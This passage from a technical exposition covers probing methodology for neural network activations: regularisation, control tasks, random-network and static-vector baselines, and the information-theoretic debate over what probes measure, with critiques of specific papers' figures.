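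They split 300 pairs of answers (600 activations) 80/20, keeping both answers of a pair on the same side, which gave 480 training examples and 120 test examples. Each activation has 2,560 numbers, so by Cover's count a probe without a penalty could fit any labelling of the training set, barring special alignments. With C = 0.1, α is 1/(2 × 0.1 × 480), or 0.0104, and the weight vector has length at most about 8.2.

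The property is clearly decodable. The best probe, at layer 26 of 36, classified 119 of the 120 test examples correctly (99.2 per cent), while probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50 per cent at every layer. The researchers seem to have picked layer 26 by its test accuracy, but accuracy was above 95 per cent from about layer 17 on, so the choice cannot have inflated the score by much. The probe also scored above 95 per cent on a second dataset that mentions times explicitly.

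Before fitting, Rios-Sialer and colleagues standardised each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation, using the training set's means and standard deviations. Without this step, the L2 penalty would discourage the probe from using numbers with low variance, because they need larger weights. Their explanation, that numbers with high variance would otherwise dominate the penalty, is a little misleading. Suppose two numbers are equally informative, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 0.1. To change the probe's score by 1 for each standard deviation, the first needs a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 10. The squared weights are 0.01 and 100, so the penalty is 10,000 times as large for the second, and the probe will mostly rely on the first. After standardisation, both need a weight of 1 and are penalised equally, which is also scikit-learn's stated reason for standardising.

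Standardisation can amplify noise. If a number barely varies and its variation is mostly noise, dividing by its tiny standard deviation puts that noise on the same scale as the variation in the other numbers. The probe's weights also apply to the standardised numbers, so to use its direction on the original activations, you have to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its number.

### Shrinkage and effective degrees of freedom

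Even standardised activations vary much more in some directions than in others, because their numbers are correlated. The effect of the penalty on each direction is easiest to derive for ridge regression, which predicts a numerical label by least squares. After subtracting the means from the activations and the labels, ridge regression minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The principal directions v₁, v₂, … of the training activations are perpendicular to one another, and the activations' positions along any two of them are uncorrelated. Let sⱼ² be the total squared variation along vⱼ, so that sⱼ² = Σᵢ (hᵢ·vⱼ)². Let cⱼ be the part of w that lies along vⱼ, and let rⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ(hᵢ·vⱼ), which measures how strongly that direction varies with the label. The problem then splits into a separate one for each direction, which is to minimise

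sⱼ²cⱼ² − 2rⱼcⱼ + λcⱼ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives cⱼ = rⱼ/(sⱼ² + λ). Without the penalty it would be rⱼ/sⱼ², so the penalty multiplies the weight along each direction by

sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)

Directions with much more variation than λ keep almost all of their weight, and those with much less lose almost all of it. The fractions of weight kept, summed over all directions, give the probe's effective degrees of freedom, which measure how closely the fit follows the training labels. Changing one training label slightly changes the probe's prediction for that example by some fraction of the change, and these fractions, summed over all the examples, also equal the effective degrees of freedom.

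For four directions with s² of 1000, 100, 10 and 1, the factors are:

| s² | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 3.40 | 2.49 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty, the probe would have 4 effective degrees of freedom. With λ = 10, it still has four weights but only about 2.49 effective degrees of freedom.

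Logistic regression has no exact formula of this kind, but a similar one holds approximately while the weights are small. Each example then counts for a quarter as much as in least squares, and the factor becomes s²/(s² + 4/C). In the study of time, C is 0.1, so 4/C is 40. The standardised training set has a total squared variation of 480 × 2,560, or about 1.23 million, in at most 479 directions. That is an average of at least 2,565 per direction, and a direction with that much variation keeps about 98 per cent of its weight. The penalty may therefore be rather mild here, even though it is stronger than the default of C = 1.0. This is only a rough guide, because weights along directions with little variation shrink far more and the approximation gets worse as the probe's predictions become more confident.

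### How the penalty turns the probe

Because the penalty shrinks some directions more than others, it changes the direction of w as well as its length. With a very strong penalty, w is close to zero and the probe gives every example nearly the same probability. Every example in a class then pulls on the weights equally hard. For two classes of equal size, the balance between this pull and the penalty gives

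w ≈ (μ₊ − μ₋) / (8α)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes. The probe points along the difference of class means, and unequal class sizes change only its length.

A weaker penalty lets the probe's weights reflect how noisy each direction is. Suppose the activations have two independent directions with normally distributed noise. Along the first, the class means are 4 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 2. Along the second, the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5. A very strong penalty gives weights in the ratio 4:1, the same as the ratio of the differences between the means. With plenty of data and almost no penalty, each weight is proportional to the difference between the means divided by the variance, so the ratio becomes 1:4. The two weight vectors are 62 degrees apart, and accuracy is about 86 per cent with the very strong penalty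 and 92 per cent with almost none.

The weakly penalised probe performs better here because there is enough data to estimate the noise. With few examples, a low-variance direction can appear to separate the classes by chance, and a weak penalty lets the probe put a large weight on it.

Probes that point in perpendicular directions can also have the same accuracy. In this example, a probe that uses only the first direction scores 84 per cent, and so does one that uses only the second. The first direction might represent whether an answer is long-term, and the second how formal it is, in a dataset where long-term answers tend to be more formal. The researcher could not tell from test accuracy on that dataset which direction the probe had found, and shifting the model's activations along one could have a very different effect from shifting them along the other.

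The problem is worse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The 480 training activations in the study of time leave at least 2,080 dimensions in which none of them varies. Adding weight in those dimensions changes no training prediction, so the loss stays the same whatever the weights are. The L2 penalty sets these weights to zero because they make the weight vector longer without reducing the loss. The resulting probe is unique, but its direction lies within the space that the training examples happen to span.

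The strength of the L2 penalty matters when choosing a direction for editing. In *The Geometry of Truth*, the difference of means and logistic regression had similar accuracy, but the difference of means had more influence on the model's output. A stronger penalty brings the logistic regression direction closer to the difference of means only if the activations have not been standardised. If they have, then as the penalty grows, the direction converted back to the original scale approaches the difference of means with each coordinate divided by its variance.

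Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted the model's preferences by adding a vector to its activations, but it is unclear which vector they used. They define it as a difference of class means in their glossary but take it from the probe's weights in their methods sections. With their penalty and standardisation, the two directions could differ considerably. Adding the vector worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate.

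They also report that the first two principal directions show no separation between short-term and long-term answers, and conclude that the property is geometrically subtle. But the first direction accounts for only 2 to 5 per cent of the variance, so the two together account for at most 10 per cent. The property could lie along the third or tenth direction and still vary substantially.

### Choosing the strength, and L1 as an alternative

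Researchers usually choose the penalty by trying strengths spaced by a constant factor, such as C = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, ..., 100, and comparing them on validation data. If the best value is at the end of the range, they should extend it. scikit-learn's LogisticRegressionCV automates the search, but the researcher still has to keep related examples in the same fold. Researchers should normally repeat the search at each layer, because the amount of variation in each direction differs between layers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report one value of C for all 36 layers. Their best accuracy was 99.2 per cent, so a search could hardly have improved it, though it might have changed the probe's direction.

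Accuracy is often a poor guide to the best penalty because it depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls. Halving w and b changes every probability but no predicted label. Cross-entropy on the validation set is more sensitive to such changes, so it is a better criterion for a monitor that needs reliable probabilities. For a probe whose direction matters, the angle between the directions learned at different penalty strengths is also worth computing. If several values of C give nearly the same accuracy but directions 60 degrees apart, the validation data don't determine which direction to interpret, and only an intervention on the model can show which one affects its output.

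The L1 penalty replaces the sum of squared weights with the sum of their absolute values. An L2 penalty pulls on each weight in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight approaches zero. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard on small and large weights, and it sets many of them to exactly zero. This makes L1 useful for finding a small set of numbers in the activation that is enough to predict a property. But if two numbers are copies of each other, L2 divides the weight equally between them, while the L1 penalty is the same whether the weight is shared or all placed on one. A weight of zero under L1 therefore does not show that the number contains no information about the property.

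## Control tasks and probe selectivity

A part-of-speech probe can score well on held-out text by memorising words, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The probe learns to recognise each word in the activations, learns its tag from the training labels and applies that tag in new sentences. This can work whether or not the network represents parts of speech. To find out how much of a score could come from memorisation, researchers train the same probe on random labels, which the network cannot have represented.

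### Why held-out text does not expose memorised words

Held-out testing exposes a probe that has memorised individual examples, because those examples are not in the test set. But a random split of sentences still puts occurrences of most of the common words in both the training and test sets. Linguists call a word such as "the" a type, and each occurrence of it in a text a token.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave each held-out word the tag it most often had in the training data, ignoring the sentence around it. This method got 89.9 per cent of the tags right. The linear probe that Hewitt and Liang trained on ELMo scored 97.2 per cent on text from the same newspaper corpus, so memorising each word's most common tag could account for most of that score.

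A researcher could keep all tokens of a word on the same side of the train/test split, as the study of character information did. The probe then gains no advantage from memorising words, but its score applies only to words missing from the training data, which make up a small part of ordinary text.

### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang kept the usual split and measured the memorisation instead. For part-of-speech tagging, their method has four steps:

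1. For every word type in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same probabilities as the tags have in the real data.
2. Relabel every token, in the training and held-out text alike, with the random tag of its type.
3. Train a fresh copy of the probe on the same activations with the new labels.
4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

The relabelled data are the control task, and the difference in step 4 is the probe's selectivity. If "run" draws the tag "determiner", it keeps that tag in both "they run every day" and "a long run". Hewitt and Liang call this fixed link between word and label the task's structure, and it lets a probe apply the tags it has memorised to new sentences. They call the draw in step 1 the task's randomness. Because the tags are random, nothing the network learned about English helps to predict them, so the probe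 has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

Even perfect memorisation cannot reach 100 per cent, because some held-out words never occur in the training data. Suppose that 97 per cent of held-out tokens belong to types from the training data, and that guessing the most common label is right for 13 per cent of the rest. The ceiling is then

0.97 × 100% + 0.03 × 13% ≈ 97.4%

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe finds the word that each word grammatically depends on, instead of assigning it a tag. In "she was running the office", "office" depends on "running". For the control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, so that it always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

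### Selectivity on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks that have a hidden layer between the activation and the 45 tag scores. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
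| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Because the probe has so much spare capacity, the 0.1-point gain is not evidence that ELMo stores part of speech in a nonlinear form.

The plain linear probe also memorised a lot. ELMo's activations have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 tags has 46,080 weights, not counting the constant terms. A rank-10 probe reduces the activation to ten weighted sums and computes all 45 scores from them, using only 10,690 weights. Its accuracy was 7.2 points lower than the plain probe's on the random tags but only 0.2 points lower on the real ones. This suggests that ten directions are almost enough to predict English parts of speech, but that arbitrary labels need more.

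Selectivity was much lower for dependency edges. A bilinear probe, which has a weight for every product of a number in one word's activation and a number in the other's, scored 89.0 per cent on the real task and 82.4 on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, which is the figure for a version trained with dropout.) The probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control (93.0) than on the real task (92.3). These values are not comparable with those for tagging, because memorising one of three rules per word is easier than memorising one of 45 tags.

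### Restraints that worked and restraints that did not

Limiting the rank or the size of the hidden layer was one of three restraints that made tagging probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. Another was training on fewer sentences, 4,000 or 400 instead of 39,832. A probe can memorise a word's label only if the word appears in its training data, but it can learn what nouns have in common from a modest sample. On dependency edges, however, the smaller training sets also greatly reduced accuracy on the real task.

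Weight decay (here, the L2 penalty) also worked, especially for dependency edges, but only at some strengths, which weren't obvious in advance. The usual method of choosing the strength by validation accuracy won't reliably find them. Memorised words help on validation sentences for the same reason they help on test sentences, so a search based only on real-task accuracy doesn't favour probes that memorise less.

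Dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It did not reliably help probes with hidden layers. At a rate of 0.4, the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer tagging probe fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Dropout raised the selectivity of the simpler probes, from 26.0 to 29.8 for the linear probe and from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear one. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, made little difference to tagging. Hewitt and Liang list it among the failures, although their detailed results show that it made the hidden-layer probes for dependency edges more selective.

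### Comparing layers

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe, but selectivity ranked the layers the other way round:

| Activations | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
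| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

They suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. This would explain the 0.6-point gap even if both layers represent parts of speech equally well. The second layer's higher selectivity does not show that it represents them better, because the increase comes only from a lower control score. The bilinear probe's selectivity on dependency edges was also 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, which contradicts the paper's claim that the second layer is more selective for every probe and both tasks.

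The same problem affects newer work. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part-of-speech data in six African languages and plotted selectivity at every layer of seven language models. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones, and fell slightly at the end. They interpreted this pattern as reflecting how grammatical information is distributed across the layers, which matches other findings. But selectivity would also rise if word identity became harder to recover in later layers. A reader needs both the real and control accuracies to tell these explanations apart, but the paper's appendix plots only the real accuracy on its own.

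A control task assigns labels to words, so it has no obvious counterpart for Aduah and Meyer's other two tasks, one on the topics of whole news articles and the other on names that span several words. For these tasks, they compared their probes with probes on untrained networks instead. Many current probes, such as those that flag dangerous requests, also classify whole prompts that rarely recur. The closest equivalent for them would be to assign random labels to something that does recur, such as a prompt template or a topic.

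### The case against control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but object that control tasks remove the ambiguity in language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the probe never needs the rest of the sentence.

Control tasks leave out context by design, because they are meant to measure what a probe can learn from word identity alone. Selectivity, the tagging accuracy minus the control accuracy, is therefore not the part of the score that the network contributed, though it is often read that way. A control task is easier than tagging because it requires no context, but harder because similar words have unrelated labels, so the difference between the two accuracies doesn't isolate any single factor. The linear probe's selectivity on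 ELMo was 26 points, yet the probe beat Zhang and Bowman's context-free method by only about 7 points.

Pimentel and colleagues also note that the best solver for a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. The table returns the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word did not occur there. They are right, but this makes the control easier to interpret, because a solver that uses only word identity defines the ceiling. Selectivity would also identify such a table correctly, because the table would score about 90 per cent on the real tags and close to the ceiling on the random ones, making its selectivity negative.

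They also ask what is wrong with memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising thousands of words. The answer depends on whether ELMo or the probe did the memorising. If ELMo's activations group "the" with other determiners, ELMo learned that during its own training, whereas a grouping the probe learned from 39,832 labelled sentences shows nothing about ELMo. The objection is stronger against choosing probes to maximise selectivity, because a network may have stored irregular facts about individual words, and a probe too constrained to memorise anything could miss them.

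The two papers also disagree about what a low-selectivity probe gets wrong. Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the corpus treats it as singular. They suspect that the probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name in a way that ELMo does not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the hidden-layer probe makes fewer errors overall, so the simpler probe is more misleading. A few examples cannot settle this disagreement. Pimentel and colleagues base their position on the view that probing should measure mutual information. The next section explains that view and "control functions", their alternative to control tasks.

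### A probe made from the network itself

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different problem. They wanted a probe that adds as little as possible of its own, so they had GPT-2, a 2019 language model, do the classification. The input is the sentence followed by the word in question, and GPT-2 has to produce a symbol for the word's tag. GPT-2's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the input. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

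| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the prompting probe was barely more accurate than always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns little by itself. But on the trained GPT-2 it scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, the highest of the three probes, which makes it the least selective. All three control scores fell sharply on the random network, so Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

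They are right about this, and it contradicts Hewitt and Liang's statement that only the probe itself can learn a control task. The random labels are not in the activations, but the word identities are, and they are easier to read from some networks than from others. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers relies on these differences. Selectivity is therefore best defended as a measurement of a probe and a set of activations together.

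The prompting probe can memorise arbitrary labels for thousands of words when GPT-2 has its trained weights, so the results do not show that it learns little. Its prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, which provide almost nothing it can use when their weights are random. The comparison with the linear probe is also uneven, because the linear probe read only the last layer while the hidden-layer probe read a mixture of all twelve.

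### Shuffled labels

A simpler baseline shuffles the labels across individual examples, so that "the" might be labelled a verb in one sentence and an adjective in the next. A probe with enough weights can fit these labels in training, but what it learns does not carry over to held-out text. Its accuracy there should be at chance, as it was in the study of short-term and long-term answers.

If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores well above chance on held-out data, something is wrong with the procedure, such as choosing the best layer on test data. But this test can't show whether a probe has memorised words, because shuffling destroys the link between a word and its label. A control task is in effect a shuffle that gives each word a random label and keeps that label the same wherever the word occurs.

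### Networks with random weights

Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of a score the input and the architecture can explain without any learning by the network. Zhang and Bowman did this with LSTMs, recurrent networks that were then standard for language, using a probe with one hidden layer. They also varied the amount of labelled data for the probe. The table shows tagging accuracy in per cent:

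| Probe's training data | Best trained network | Untrained network | Most common tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| 10 per cent | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| 1 per cent | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |

Training the network seems to add only about 3 points when the probe is trained on all the data, but it adds about 20 when the probe gets 1 per cent. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to name the words near a given position, and these worked better on untrained networks than on any trained one. Random weights mix the words together but leave them recoverable, while training discards some of that detail.

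*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make this comparison routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for chance, so it found regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on a BERT model with random weights classified 300 film-review sentences as positive or negative with non-trivial accuracy.

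The dead salmon is an imperfect analogy for a probe on a random network. The salmon has no information about the photographs, but a random network still receives the words, and "awful" will shift its activations in a consistent way, so sentiment can be decoded from them. It would be a mistake to credit this to what BERT learned in training, and the paper itself lists such a mismatch between measurement and claim as a separate type of error.

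To test whether training matters, the paper recommends giving the network fresh random weights B times and fitting a probe each time. If the probe on the trained network scores higher than all of these, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 random networks. The paper reports that this test removes some false discoveries and substantially shrinks the apparent effects. It also suggests resetting only one block of layers, to see whether that block matters, or using partly trained versions of the network. Randomly rotating the activations, which the paper also suggests, is not a useful control for a linear probe's accuracy, because a refitted probe can rotate its weights in the same way and get the same score with the same L2 penalty.

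The score of a random-network baseline depends heavily on what is randomised. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe on that layer scored 96.3 per cent. A probe on ELMo's second layer scored only slightly higher, so by this baseline alone the second layer seems to add almost nothing. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, and their best probe reached only 47.89. The data and probes also differed between the two studies, which may explain some of the gap.

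### Static word vectors

Control tasks and comparisons with random networks don't show whether a probe relies on information that depends on context. Nouns tend to occur near similar words, so even a method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence can place nouns close together. A probe trained on these vectors could tag most nouns correctly without memorising them one by one. It would then have high selectivity and easily outperform a probe trained on a random network.

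*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests this explanation on claims that language models contain a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict where places are and when historical figures died. Barenholtz repeated this with static vectors such as GloVe, which summarise the words that tend to occur near each word, and averaged the vectors of the words in each name. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so places that share a name have different vectors. The results below are for held-out items that have such a vector. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

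| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Fixed vectors explain about half of the variation, or about four fifths when each vector is already matched to the right place or person. Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia on coordinates, which is true of R², but Pythia's error for a typical place is less than half as large. The article vectors also have an advantage, because each item is already identified and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

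The language models mainly add better sorting into countries and centuries. Predicting each place's position as the average for its true country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true latitudes was only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every method did worse than predicting the average. These results are weak evidence for a map, but they don't rule one out, and the largest model he tested has only 7 billion parameters.

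He applied the same baseline to claims about pain and emotion. Static vectors separated descriptions of pain from matched control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The language models could all separate pain from intense positive experiences, but static vectors were much weaker at this, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71. For emotions, he used stories written by another language model that was told never to name the emotion. Static vectors still distinguished each of twelve emotions from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A story about grief can avoid the word "grief" and still use other words associated with it, so the ban does not rule out an explanation based on words. He did not use the stories from the original study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result tests that study's method and not its measurements.

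A static baseline shows how well a probe can predict a property from word vectors that ignore context. These vectors contain knowledge drawn from billions of words of text, so a language model that matches the baseline may still have learned the property. The relevant evidence that the model works something out from the sentence is how much better a probe does with the model's representations than with static vectors on the same items.

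## The argument that probing measures mutual information

Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate what the activations encode from what the probe has learned. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a probe should learn as much as it can, because the aim of probing is to measure how much information the activations carry about a property, however hard that information is to extract. Their argument favours larger probes. It also implies, as they accept, that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network.

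### From cross-entropy to a lower bound

The argument has four steps:

1. A probing study asks how much an activation tells us about a property, such as a word's part of speech.
2. The natural measure of how much one variable tells us about another is their mutual information.
3. A probe's cross-entropy on new data gives a lower bound on the mutual information.
4. The right probe is therefore the one with the lowest cross-entropy, however complex it is, because it gives the tightest bound.

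Mutual information is a difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits. If T is the tag of a randomly chosen word and p(t) is the frequency of tag t, the entropy of the tags is

H(T) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. In the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used, some of the 16 tags are much more common than others, and the entropy is 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation R and makes perfect use of it. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

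I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows the true probability p(t | r) of each tag given an activation r, so nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. A probe provides its own probabilities q(t | r), and its cross-entropy at r splits into two parts:

−Σₜ p(t | r) log₂ q(t | r) = −Σₜ p(t | r) log₂ p(t | r) + Σₜ p(t | r) log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

The first part is the uncertainty that really remains at r. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. This follows from the fact that ln x is never greater than x − 1, so that Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σq − Σp = 0. Averaging over all activations gives the probe's overall cross-entropy, H_q:

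H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + average KL divergence

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The gap between the two sides of the bound is the average KL divergence. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of activation, and a word is a noun 90 per cent of the time with the first kind and 10 per cent of the time with the second. The uncertainty about whether the word is a noun is 1 bit without the activation and 0.47 bits with it, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A probe that gives the likelier tag a probability of 70 per cent instead of 90 has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits, so its estimate of the mutual information is 0.36 bits. The difference of 0.17 bits is the KL divergence. The probe's accuracy is 90 per cent whether it gives the likelier tag a probability of 70 or 90 per cent.

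The bound holds only for new data, because a probe that has memorised its training labels has near-zero cross-entropy on them whatever the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues therefore trained 50 neural networks of various sizes for each estimate, chose the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy and computed the estimate on the test data.

If the goal is to measure mutual information, step 4 follows from the derivation. Pimentel and colleagues reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction as a false dichotomy. A probe can learn to predict the tags of new words from their activations only if the activations carry information about the tags.

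### Control functions and gain

A high estimate still needs a baseline, because the word alone reveals much of its part of speech. Where a control task changes the labels, a control function changes the activations. The functions that Pimentel and colleagues use replace each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the influence of the rest of the sentence. By the data processing inequality, no function c of the activation can carry more information about the tag than the activation does:

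I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

They call the difference the gain:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Since c(R) is computed from R, someone who knows R learns nothing more from c(R). The gain therefore equals the conditional mutual information I(T; R | c(R)), which is how much information about T the activation adds for someone who already knows the word. This is clearer than selectivity, which doesn't isolate the contribution of context.

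To estimate the gain, the researchers train one probe on the activations and another on the word vectors, and subtract the first cross-entropy from the second. They did this for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. The word vectors came from fastText, a method that builds a word's vector partly from the pieces of its spelling. Besides part of speech, they tested dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. These are some of their results, in bits:

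| Task | Label entropy | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Dependency labels, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dependency labels, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

For part of speech, the estimated gain over fastText was positive in only five of the eleven languages, including Marathi, where the estimate rests on just 412 test words. For dependency labels, the estimated gain was positive in all eleven and largest in English.

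Pimentel and colleagues write that BERT encodes at most 12 per cent more information than the baseline. That figure is the English gain of 0.55 bits divided by the total label entropy. The same gain is 16 per cent of the 3.48 bits that fastText provides and 55 per cent of the 1.00 bit that fastText leaves unexplained. They are right that part of speech depends mostly on the word, but BERT's contribution to dependency labels looks small only because the word already provides most of the information about them.

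### Why some estimates are negative

The true gain cannot be negative, so the Turkish result needs an explanation. Each probe's cross-entropy includes its own KL divergence, and the two do not cancel:

estimated gain = true gain − KL(probe on BERT) + KL(probe on word vectors)

An estimate of −0.13 therefore means that, apart from sampling error, the BERT probe's divergence is at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. BERT's activations may well identify the word, but a probe with limited training data has to learn how to read the word from those activations, while fastText provides a vector made for that purpose.

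A positive estimate can be wrong for the same reason. Besides fastText, Pimentel and colleagues tried a separate learned vector for each word and fixed random vectors. All three identify the word, so in principle they carry the same information about its tag. Yet in English, the remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.39 bits with fastText, 0.64 with learned vectors and 0.72 with random ones. This range of 0.33 bits comes entirely from how hard the vectors are for the probes to use, and it is twice the gain of 0.16 bits that the paper credits to BERT. A random vector is useless for a word missing from the training data, whereas a fastText vector can still reflect a familiar ending. These estimates are useful for comparing probes trained on the same data, but they are too rough to measure mutual information.

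### Why a perfect probe reveals nothing about the network

The more surprising part of the argument assumes that every activation is unique, so that no two sentences, and no two positions in a sentence, produce the same one. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work backwards from the activations to the sentence S. Applying the data processing inequality in both directions gives

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

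The first and last quantities are equal, so the middle one equals them too. The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. The same holds for every layer, and for any other network with unique activations.

If W is the word itself, the true gain is then

G = I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W)

The quantity being estimated is how much the sentence reveals about a word's tag beyond the word itself. This is a property of English and doesn't depend on BERT. Better probes bring the estimate closer to a number that is the same for all networks, so the advice to use the best possible probe undermines probing as a way to study a network. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and suggest that future work should define and measure ease of extraction instead, but they don't attempt it themselves.

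Li and colleagues' linear probe was about 51 points more accurate on GPT-2's activations than on those of a copy with random weights. If both networks' activations identify the text, both carry the same information about the tags, and the entire difference in accuracy comes from how easily a linear probe can extract it.

### Whether activations identify the text

Pimentel and colleagues assume that different sentences get different vectors. They argue that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two random vectors would almost never coincide. But a network computes its activations rather than drawing them at random, and it could map every sentence to the same vector, so the assumption needs a better argument.

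In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and include GPT-2 and Llama, almost surely give different prompts different final activations. They treat the distance between two prompts' final activations as a function of the network's weights. Because this function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability one, and they prove that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

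They also looked for exceptions in trained models. They made about five billion comparisons per test among 100,000 prompts and found no two prompts with the same final activation. They counted a pair as identical only if the activations were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. The proof does not cover BERT, which uses context from both directions, but it makes the assumption much more plausible than it was in 2020.

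The assumption fails for single tokens in left-to-right models, because a token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. The first word of "Love is blind" therefore has the same activation as the first word of "Love your neighbour", although one is a noun and the other a verb. A probe on the last token doesn't have this problem. Nikolaou and colleagues write that missing information is not why probes fail, but this is true only if the text read so far determines the property. Even then, the mutual information between the activation and the property is a fact about the text so far, not about the network.

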